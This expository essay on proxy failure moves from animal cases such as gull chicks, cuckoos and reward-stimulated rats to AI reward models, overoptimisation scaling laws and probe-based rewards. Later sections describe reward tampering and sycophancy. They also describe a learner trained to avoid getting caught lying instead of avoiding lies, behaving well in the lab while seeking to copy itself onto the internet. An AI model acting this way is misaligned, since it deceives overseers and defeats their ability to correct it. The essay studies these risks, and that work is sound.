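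### John and colleagues' general account

John and colleagues think such failures share a mechanism that also operates in governments, companies and schools. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

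In this account, the regulator is whatever has the goal, here the colonial government. The agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, and the proxy is the measure it bases the reward on. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to have intentions. In addiction, for example, the regulator is the brain's system for ranking behaviour, and the agents are the competing patterns that represent plans and habits.

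Pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions. The first is feedback, meaning that the proxy has consequences for the agents. The second is complexity, meaning that some ways of raising the proxy are partly independent of the goal. If people are rewarded for rat tails, they can collect more by killing rats, which serves the goal, or by breeding them, which doesn't. If breeding is easier, people will shift towards it. John and colleagues suggest that more complex systems offer more easy ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal, but concede that nobody has rigorously tested this.

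*The sterile society* argues that pursuing a complex goal directly often takes too much computation and energy, so living systems rely on simpler indicators. Oliver Braganza's earlier *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* makes a related point about institutions. An exam can contain only so many questions, and a journal must accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether its result will hold up.

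Some loss occurs even if nobody games the measure. Suppose the proxy P is the goal G plus unrelated noise N, both normally distributed around zero. The expected value of the goal for a candidate with proxy score p is then

E[G | P = p] = p · var(G) / (var(G) + var(N))

If the goal and the noise vary equally, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. Stricter selection widens the gap between score and goal value, because the highest scorers are likely to have been lucky. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose classification John and colleagues discuss, call this the regressional form. In the extremal form, selection pushes beyond the range in which proxy and goal were correlated, as with the exaggerated beak. In the causal form, an action raises the proxy without advancing the goal, as with the electrode. In the adversarial form, others exploit the proxy for their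 own ends, as cuckoos do.

Several of the twenty commentaries published with the article question how much the theory covers. Jakob Kapeller and three colleagues point out that many measures are bad from the start, even without feedback to make them worse. Academic publishers earn profit margins of 20 to 40%, but much of that comes from subsidies and researchers' unpaid work, so their profits were never a good measure of performance. The objection also applies to the gulls, because the chicks' cue failed as soon as Tinbergen changed the beak, although nobody had rewarded beaks for becoming redder. John and colleagues partly anticipate this by saying that a proxy reflects only the finite set of environments that shaped it, so even random change should tend to separate it from the goal. Outdated cues fit that description, but the feedback in the main theory plays little part in it.

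Bruce Burns compares proxies with mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These shortcuts make mistakes but do not seem to get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because a person's memory has no aims that conflict with the person's own, whereas the people of Hanoi wanted income more than they wanted fewer rats. The remedy may then be to align the conflicting aims instead of searching for a better measure. Burns's explanation fits cuckoos and rat breeders well but addiction badly, because the drug corrupts the measure even though a pattern of connections in the brain has no rival aim.

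Other commentators ask whose goal counts. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, argues that natural selection is too slow to set the goals of a living person, so those goals must come from patterns of reward. On his account, addiction works by the same mechanism as any other choice and differs only in that the preference for the drug is temporary. A real goal is one that survives such preferences. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (2024), Pernu argues that whether a proxy fails depends on how broad a view the observer takes. Aspartame supports his view because it defeats the receptor's evolutionary function but gives dieters what they want, which is why John and colleagues call it "proxy appropriation" rather than failure. Deciding whose goal counts is easier when someone has stated the goal in advance, as the officials in Hanoi had.

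### What limits the damage in animals

Proxies usually fail only partially. Most gull chicks get fed, and most people who like sugar do not eat it all day. Several things limit a flawed drive, though each has weaknesses.

Satiety limits how long a drive can run. Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, so even a greatly exaggerated food cue eventually loses its power. Ainslie notes that most rewards depend on appetite in this way. The current in the rats' brains was rewarding whether or not they were hungry, and it did not fill them up. Drug tolerance resembles satiety in that the same dose has less effect, but it leads users to take more.

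When an animal relies on several cues, how it combines them also matters. Suppose a parent bird responds to open mouths and to calls, and a normal brood scores 4 on each (the numbers here are invented). If the parent adds the scores, the brood gets 8, and a lone cuckoo that scores 1 for its single mouth can match it by scoring 7 for calls. If the parent multiplies them, the brood gets 16, and the cuckoo would need a call score of 16. If the parent responds only to the weaker cue, the cuckoo can't match the brood by calling more. It is therefore safer to require cues to agree than to let a strong one make up for a weak one. Barn swallows also defend themselves at other stages, by attacking adult cuckoos and rejecting foreign eggs.

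Heather Browning and Walter Veit, in another of the commentaries, recommend a similar remedy for research on animal welfare. Researchers in that field relied heavily on stress hormones, so they long neglected whether animals had good experiences. John and colleagues warn that adding measures can start an endless cycle of gaming and correction. Browning and Veit think that a few well-chosen measures, each tied to a different aspect of welfare, can stop the cycle.

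The body checks some cues against their later effects, as when the gut signals that sugar has arrived after a sweet taste. These checks are harder to fool than taste alone, because a sweetener would have to act like sugar in the intestine as well as on the tongue. But they only help if the signal comes soon enough for the brain to link it to its cause. Nausea can put someone off a food after one meal, whereas liver damage from alcohol may take decades to appear.

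Competing drives limit one another. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe the hypothalamus as separate circuits for needs such as feeding, drinking and mating, and the striatum as a region that arbitrates between them like a parliament. Each need is an imperfect stand-in for evolutionary success, but together they are a better one than any single need pursued to excess. In addiction, the system is stuck on one goal. Addiction also weakens the competition between drives, because the brain becomes less sensitive to dopamine, which lowers the value of the alternatives.

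Selection also continues to act on the drives themselves. Ainslie mentions a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. Such corrections take generations and do not always restore an accurate signal. In early pregnancy, a mother's body once used its own luteinizing hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it. John and colleagues describe successive rounds in which embryos produced more of the hormone and mothers required more, until the amounts became very large. The species survived, but mothers and embryos now devote much more of their resources to the signal.

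The same four failures would produce different signs in an AI system that learns from a reward model or a probe. The expectations in the table are inferences from the animal case. Researchers already know the first as over-optimisation of a reward model.

| Failure | Animal case | What a designer should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| A stimulus stronger than the natural one | Gull chicks prefer an exaggerated beak | Outputs score higher than any example the detector learned from and exaggerate one or two features, while independent human judges find them no better or worse |
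| Another organism exploits the detector | Cuckoo chicks beg like a whole brood | High scores cluster around text from one outside source, such as a web page or another AI system, and new tricks appear after each repair |
| Direct stimulation of reward | Rats press a lever for current | Reward rises sharply with no matching change in the work, because the system has altered the scoring program or the activations that the probe reads; effort on other tasks falls |
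| A cue outlives its environment | Sweetness no longer signals scarce energy | Scores stay steady while human ratings fall after a change in users or tasks, with no sign that anyone has manipulated the detector |

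## How far does the comparison between a genome and an AI designer hold?

Anyone who expects an AI system to fail the way gulls and rats do assumes that its designer is in much the same position as a genome. AI safety writers draw the analogy between evolution and AI in two ways. Some compare evolution with a training run, and the human brain with the finished model. Others compare the genome, and the drives it specifies, with the code and reward function that a designer writes before training begins. The two versions are easy to confuse, but they support different predictions.

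### Evolution as a training run, or the genome as code

Training a neural network involves two algorithms. One is the network itself, which might take in the screen of a game and pick a move. The other edits the network, usually by gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Evolution similarly edited the genome, and the edits that lasted were mostly those that left more copies of an animal's genes in later generations, through its own young or its relatives'. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness. In the first analogy, fitness corresponds to the training target and the brain to the trained network.

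Byrnes rejects the analogy named in the title of *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He instead compares the genome to the code that an engineer writes for a game-playing program, and a lifetime of learning to the program's training.

| In AI | Evolution as the training run | The genome as code |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers | No counterpart | Evolution |
| The training procedure | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime |
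| The training target or reward | Genetic fitness | Innate drives |
| The trained model | The human brain | An adult's skills and values |

Contraception shows why the choice of analogy matters. In the first analogy, a couple who use it are like a trained system that no longer pursues its training target, which suggests that training on even a perfect target can produce a mind that wants something else. In the second, the couple pursue their rewards faithfully, and the fault lies in a reward function that rewards sex rather than having children. This suggests that a designer will get something close to what the reward function rewards, and so should choose that function carefully. People's values can still differ from their rewards in the second analogy, as when someone refuses an addictive drug, but the gap is much narrower than the one between human wishes and genetic fitness.

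Byrnes defines the first analogy by three features. An automated search finds the final algorithm, the search does the real design work while the engineers try to understand the result, and the algorithm is intelligent without the search still running. He doubts that general AI will be developed this way. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them by hand, and they take too much compute to run for a search to try millions of them. Automated search makes sense for an algorithm that recognises trucks, which is very complicated but takes little compute to run.

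Language models fit Byrnes's division awkwardly. Gradient descent does most of the design inside them, engineers struggle to interpret the result, and the finished model answers questions with its weights fixed, so all three features are present to some degree. But evolution produced newborns, who know very little, whereas a language model finishes training with extensive knowledge, like an adult. Byrnes responds that he does not expect language models to reach general intelligence, a view many AI researchers dispute.

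### The warning from evolution

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known users of the first analogy. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, summarises the argument as follows: evolution is like the error measure on which developers train a model, and humans do not want to minimise that measure, so AIs will not want to minimise theirs. Yudkowsky adds that human evolution is the only case anyone has observed of such a process producing general intelligence. Soares's favourite illustration is that selection for fitness gave people a liking for ice cream, and only while it is frozen, rather than for whatever they believe will help their genes. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses such tastes to warn general readers that an AI's eventual wants may seem just as strange to its makers.

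In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares makes the modest claim that people regularly trade fitness against other things they value, which is hard to deny. His stronger claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the strong claim on the grounds that there are billions of humans, so human intelligence has been an enormous success by fitness, the supposed training target. It argues that if intelligence usually stopped serving its target, the fossil record should contain intelligent species that lost interest in reproducing and died out. This is a fair point about the past, but it is weaker as a forecast, because reliable contraception is only decades old and nobody knows how human numbers will respond over the long run.

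Pope and Turner think the first analogy is the wrong one to use. They argue that no ancestral human had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could come to value it, and natural selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. Evolution's failure to make people care about fitness is therefore little evidence about how hard it is to make a learner care about a concept it does have. A critic replied to Pope that many people value doing what is right, a concept philosophers still argue over, and asked how a designer would make sure an AI valued the correct version of it. Even if a learner has the relevant concept, the designer may have to choose between rival versions.

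Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, extends the criticism to a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect such a leap often point to humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time. Pope argues that brains learn much faster than evolution does, but that for most of history nearly everything an animal learned died with it. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution makes one. Once culture let each generation keep even a ten-thousandth of what the last one had learned, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. AI developers, by contrast, use most of their computing power on one large run and keep what it learns.

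Pope also argues that each child's brain learns afresh in the world where the child grows up, with roughly the same drives as people had 100,000 years ago. The two groups are therefore separate training runs in different environments, and modern life is not a test of values that people learned on the savannah. Children today like ice cream because eating it triggers reward, not because people learned to like ripe fruit on the savannah and then misapplied that liking.

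*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a good explanation of one event in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution entirely, since the same rule would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. Pope also draws too sharp a contrast between humans and other animals, because young songbirds learn their songs from older birds. Another objector suggests that a model that reasons at great length between weight updates comes close to the conditions Pope calls unrealistic. Such reasoning still falls far short of a billion steps, although the gap may shrink.

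Part of the warning still holds under the second analogy. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans by hand 100,000 years ago because she wanted them to leave many descendants. She gave them a learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury, a taste for sugar and an urge to explore. She tested them on the savannah, made some adjustments, and left. Today they explore imaginary worlds on a screen without leaving the house, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Ev chose her rewards carefully, but the result would still astonish her. Her plan failed because humans could change their world and themselves, and she was not there to correct them. The lesson for AI therefore depends on how long developers let a system act and invent things without correcting it. Byrnes expects that they will eventually leave some systems uncorrected for a very long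 time.

In an earlier essay, Pope put about 60% of his weight on human lifetime learning when predicting how training targets turn into values, and about 4% on evolution. The rest went to other evidence, including results from machine learning, and he later shifted a lot of weight to those results. He also remarks that human learning isn't necessarily very informative about AI. It only has to be more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

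### Where the designer's position differs

A designer can inspect a trained model and fit a probe to a concept after it has formed, whereas the genome can reach a learned concept only indirectly, such as through Byrnes's detectors. A designer might therefore succeed even if the genome cannot reach most learned concepts. Turner's own list of possibilities allowed for this.

A designer's better access to the learner does not make the labels correct, however. A newborn's face detector responds to something that is actually in front of the baby, whereas a label of "honest" records somebody's judgement of a passage, so lies that fooled the labeller are labelled honest. If Byrnes is right about the genome's method, it also works afresh in every brain, while a probe fits only one network. Pope predicts that most methods for making AI safe will keep working when developers change how they build models,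 except those that rely on a model's internal structure, since different kinds of network need different tools. A designer can fit a new probe from the same labelled examples, but has to remember to do so and check the new probe.

A second difference is that a baby's drives operate while its concepts form, and influence which ones form, as its early bias towards faces probably does, whereas a language model has read an enormous amount about honesty, kindness and approval before any reward training starts. This removes the obstacle that made genetic fitness an impossible target, so it weakens Soares and Yudkowsky's inference from human evolution. It also weakens the hopeful inference from childhood. A child cannot begin by trying to please a grader, because it has no concept of one, but a language model may well have that concept, so a reward meant for honesty could instead strengthen "say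 what the grader will accept". Models also pick up some human habits directly from the text they learn from. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes language models' apparent concern for other people's approval largely to imitation of humans, who have it as an innate drive.

Evolution also had a vast number of trials. An animal with a badly designed drive died or left few young, and the species carried on. An AI designer has far fewer large runs, and a serious failure in one of them may do damage that no later run repairs. We observe only the drives that survived, so their success doesn't show that a simple reward function usually works. Evolved drives could also target whatever was easy to teach. Food, warmth and company give a learner feedback many times a day, and drives for them were good enough for reproduction,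 but a designer who needs honesty can't replace it with something easier.

Understanding can make up for some of the missing trials. The Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without having to repeat the birds' evolution. Turner and Pope make a similar argument against the claim that AI cannot acquire human-like concern for others because it will not undergo the same natural selection. They argue that selection explains how the learning process came to exist, and that engineers who understood the process could copy it. Engineers can also experiment on smaller models first. OpenAI reported that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. That result does not show whether a large model's values can be predicted the same way.

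The remaining difference lies outside the reward function. Human drives operate in a body that tires and gets full, among other people of roughly equal strength, and through a childhood of fifteen years or more in which adults notice when something is going wrong. Byrnes lists this among the obstacles to copying human social drives, since an AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society. One critic of Pope and Turner doubts that a person who had held absolute power since birth, and had learned that destroying opponents settles every dispute, would care much about anyone. Some of people's decency may come from their upbringing, so decent adults are weaker evidence that models will turn out decent. A designer can supply part of that upbringing, for instance by putting a model among others that can refuse to cooperate with it. But the model can run faster than its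 supervisors, and it has no limit like satiety unless somebody builds one in.

### The case for studying the brain's training signals

Adam Marblestone, who works on both AI and neuroscience, thinks the second analogy is worth pursuing despite these differences. Writing in the magazine Asterisk, he divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third, where the brain is richest. An animal that learned only from survival and reproduction would get feedback too late to use it, so evolution supplied many intermediate rewards, for play, exploration, warmth and company, which differ from species to species. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly the regions that Byrnes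 thinks supply the rewards. He also notes that fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. Such variety is what one would expect if these cells compute complicated rewards, though it doesn't prove that they do.

His best evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the remembered song or further from it, and the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The memory did not exist when the bird hatched, so the reward depends on something the bird learned. Matching a song is an easier case than honesty or a friend's opinion, because the memory is of a sound and the bird can hear its own attempt, but it shows that brains solve at least a simple version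 of the pointing problem.

Byrnes wants a field of research on which reward functions would produce capable agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. *Reward Function Design* and a companion essay treat human social instincts as proof that at least one exists. But people have those instincts along with a human body and upbringing, so their example doesn't guarantee that the reward function would work alone. Byrnes grants that nobody yet knows in detail how these instincts work, and that even a developer who did might leave them out under pressure from competitors. He expects an agent that learns mainly by reinforcement to have no social drives unless its programmers write them in.

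Marblestone concedes that the brain may not have much to offer AI safety if language models turn out to be enough, and that a method that works in brains might fail for a mind far more capable than ours. But the brain may be useful even if language models are enough, because in Goodfire's method a language model's reward already depends on concepts inside the model.

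## How well do reward models capture the concept they are meant to score?

Goodfire's method is an exception. Developers more often rely on a reward model, and they want its score to track something like "a careful person would prefer this answer". Nobody can write that concept in code, so the reward model has to learn it from examples, usually pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one.

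### From comparisons to a score

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the usual recipe. Developers take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score, r. They then fit the scores to people's choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

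When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log P over all the choices people made, where P is the probability the model gave to each choice. This quantity is 0.69 for a choice given a 50% chance and 0.13 for one given 88%, so less expected choices have more effect on training. P depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

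The reward model's scores then serve as the reward for training the language model, which researchers call the policy. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which averages, over the answers the new model writes, the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. If training worked perfectly, each answer would end up with

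new probability ∝ old probability × e^(c·r)

where c sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time and a bland one 90% of the time, and the reward model scores them 2 and 0. With c = 1, the helpful answer rises to about 45%. The same arithmetic raises a bad answer that the reward model happens to like.

A reward model is to its human judges roughly what Byrnes's short-term predictor is to an innate detector. In its last layer, the score is a weighted sum of activations, and a single comparison changes each weight by

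Δw = η(1 − P)(x_A − x_B)

where x_A and x_B are one unit's activity on the chosen and the rejected answer. The short-term predictor's rule has the same form, a teaching signal minus a prediction, multiplied by the input's activity. In both cases the teacher is crude, and the circuit that learns from it has access to much richer concepts. But a spider detector goes on correcting its predictor for life, whereas developers often freeze the reward model while the policy trains against it.

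### Why the same labels fit several concepts

Suppose a reward model has one unit that is active for correct answers and another for long ones, and that in every training pair the preferred answer is both correct and long while the other is neither. Both weights start at zero, so P, the probability the model gives to the preferred answer winning, is 0.5. With a learning rate η of 0.2, the first comparison raises each weight by 0.1, and later comparisons also raise them equally. The trained model predicts all the labels well, but it gives a short correct answer the same score as a long wrong one.

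A few pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one would separate the weights on length and quality, but only if someone thinks to include them. Length is only one of many features that can accompany quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

Attempts to correct for one feature can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a wordy correct answer of about 480. A reward model that scored only correctness would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest model did no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the wrong one, but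 it usually chose the wordy correct answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

When the labels don't settle which concept a network should learn, its starting point has a large influence on what it learns. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or piece of a word) to questions about values. Models with similar training objectives disagreed widely, and the models tended to overvalue common words. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced much of the disagreement to the language model from which each reward model started. Asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward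 model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one that the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data preferred "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Gemma and Llama was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then held steady. Closing most of the gap took around 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the result is what we would expect if the labels leave much of what a reward model learns undetermined. It also fits the point that a language model's concepts form before its reward training starts.

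### What researchers find inside reward models

If a reward model has learned the wrong feature, its activations may show it. Fein and colleagues built a simple probe for each bias they tested. For hedging, they took answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the same answers stated directly, averaged the final-layer activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, in the space of activations. They then removed that direction from every activation vector h before the model computed its score:

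h_new = h − (p·h)p

Before this correction, hedging a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced the bias against hedging in all five models, and similar corrections reduced biases related to length and, in most models, to an answer's position in a list. With all the corrections applied, accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In one model, removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much reduced it to almost zero.

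The method failed on sycophancy because the models seemed to represent agreeing with a mistaken user and agreeing with a correct one in much the same way. Removing the first also damaged the second. A designer can therefore use this method to remove a feature that the reward model represents separately from quality, but not one that is entangled with quality.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the features visible from the start. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features drawn from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Their reward model, SARM, computes its score as a weighted sum of these features alone:

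r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Each z is the strength of a feature and each w is its weight, so a developer can see which features produced a score and change their weights directly. GPT-4o named the features by reading the passages that activated them, giving names such as "profanity" and "bypass restriction". A feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, but its name does not settle what the model rewards. A feature that responds to technical content could reward text that looks carefully calculated as readily as a right answer.

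Even if a reward model captures its concept well, a policy trained on it might learn something else. For this reason, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues examined the policies' activations in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024). In one task they rewarded small language models for positive words, using a dictionary in which human raters had scored words from −4 to +4. They then compared the model's activations on sets such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful", and trained a probe to predict how far a word moved the activations from the neutral case. Where the probe's estimate differs from the dictionary score, the policy has probably learned something other than the raters' preferences. The probe relied on features similar to those GPT-4 independently judged relevant to the task. But the distance between activations measures how strongly a model distinguishes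 good words from bad ones, not whether it is trying to produce the good ones.

### What happens under strong optimisation

Small errors in a reward model can matter a great deal once a policy trains against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment needed too many judgements to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with these scores and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

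The simpler of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It falls back to 1.6 by d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, the same as with no optimisation. These values were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach d = 5. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2, and their curves had already turned down by then.

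For reinforcement learning, the formula d(α − β log d) fit best. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data helped once there were at least about 2,000 comparisons. Penalizing KL divergence worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal form of proxy failure. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps, much as gull chicks prefer an exaggerated beak.

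They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, k rounds would add β·d·log k to the final gold score, though they didn't test this. The retraining would restore something like the continuing correction that a short-term predictor gets from its detector.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The problem has also appeared in training with rubrics, where a judge marks each answer against a checklist. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions and tested it on a separate set of health questions. The model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step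 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Labels only give information about answers that were compared, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers should be at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average, so optimisation can gain no more than this. The KL divergence, K, separately limits the gain to √(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, so a developer should let the policy drift only until K is about log M.

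Aouad and colleagues tested the claim about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%. More labels are therefore an expensive way to improve the learned concept.

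A downturn is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

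In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), several reward models learned a bias towards answers containing the term "AI" from preference data, and so did three designs meant to be robust. Four reward models trained elsewhere, including SARM, usually preferred answers without the term in a direct test, but all four gave higher average scores to the biased answers during best-of-n sampling. That could happen if those answers were also better in other ways, in which case testing for a bias in isolation would give false reassurance.

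All these experiments assume that the gold score is right. Gao and colleagues warn that human labels can also miss what people want, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. On AXRP's episode 33 (2024), Scott Emmons describes a related problem that arises when judges see only part of what happens. He measures how much they overestimate the result. One of his two conditions for "deceptive inflation" is that this overestimate is larger than it would be under the best possible behaviour. A reward model could predict such judges' choices perfectly and still have learned to score how good a result looks rather than how good it is.

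### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes thinks this failure will become far more serious in capable systems. Suppose a reward model subtracts a point whenever it recognises a lie. The learner could come to treat either lying or getting caught as bad. If the reward model catches every lie, both lessons predict the same rewards, so training favours neither. But if some lies get through and score well, only the second lesson predicts the rewards correctly, and further training strengthens the learner's aversion to getting caught instead of an aversion to lying.

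In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes expects rule-breaking to begin with small offences that the learner could plausibly deny. Because the learner keeps being rewarded for breaking rules unnoticed, it comes to regard doing so as good in general. It might eventually behave well in the laboratory while looking for a chance to copy itself onto the internet. In a comment on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes compares the overseers' task to raising a little boy who loves climbing. Stopping him from climbing Everest is easy, but stopping him from ever wanting to would mean following him around and keeping him off every hill and climbing frame. Overseers may likewise be able to block a drastic act, but they are likely to miss the minor acts that give rise to the motive.

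One reply is that overseers need not catch every lie. Suppose a successful lie earns 2, an honest answer earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. If the reward model catches a share q of lies, lying earns 2 − 3q on average, which is less than honesty earns once q exceeds a third. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment that gives this some support. Policies trained by one reinforcement-learning method lied in about 85% of their answers when the lie detector used in training caught only about 35% of lies, and a more sensitive detector reduced the lying. But a policy that lies less because lying earns less reward may have learned only to avoid the penalty, and its answers would look the same as those of a policy that cares about honesty. The reply is therefore a better argument about behaviour under supervision than about motives.

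Another reply is that overseers can improve along with the learner. Developers could start with a trustworthy human, have that person oversee a modestly capable AI, have that AI help oversee a stronger one, and so on. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid counterargument and revised his post, although he rejects the approach for other reasons. The approach depends on every overseer being trustworthy, because an AI that has learned only to avoid getting caught will help to train the next one.

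The strongest reply for today's language models seems to be that pretraining gives them a concept of honesty and plenty of examples of honest speech. This starting point matters because, when both lessons fit the rewards, the outcome depends on what the model was already inclined to do. Byrnes applies his argument to future language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. Development may be heading that way, and a good starting point might not last. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very unlikely at first, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. This is presumably because reward-seeking earns reward in every task, while a habit suited to one task does not. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, which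 makes it easy for training to find.

Developers could also stop training before the learner's motives fit the reward too closely. Byrnes describes this option but thinks halting all learning after a set time is too crude. A learner that has stopped adjusting also keeps any mistakes it has made, so the result depends heavily on the order in which it learned things.

The argument can also apply to internal-state rewards, because a detector that reads activations can miss lies too. A reader raised this in a comment titled *Doesn't the same argument you make for behaviorist RL failing apply to any non-perfect non-behaviorist RL?*, and Byrnes agreed that it applies to at least some such rewards.

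## Can a probe on a model's activations serve as its reward?

Byrnes's concession leaves open how much an imperfect detector matters in practice. In February 2026, Goodfire reported the results of using probes as the reward for Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter language model from Google.

Goodfire chose to work on hallucinations because checking a factual claim is possible but slow. A program can check a sum instantly, but a person or a model with web search has to look up a date in a biography, and a long answer may contain dozens of such details.

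The method relies on earlier findings that a language model's activations contain information about its own errors that its answers don't use. Goodfire offers some guesses about why. The context may not make clear that the task calls for truth, since people also ask the model for fiction. Earlier post-training may have rewarded fluent confidence because nobody was checking the facts. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may be poorly connected to the part that writes the sentence.

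### Labels and detection probes

To get examples of true and false claims, Goodfire first took about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, and added an instruction asking for detail so that Gemma would give names, dates and figures. Gemma wrote four answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, then listed every checkable claim, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice on the web. Goodfire treated a claim as undecided if the two checks disagreed. Of nearly five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% unsupported and 12% undecided.

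Goodfire then trained two probes on the activations Gemma produced while reading these answers. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.

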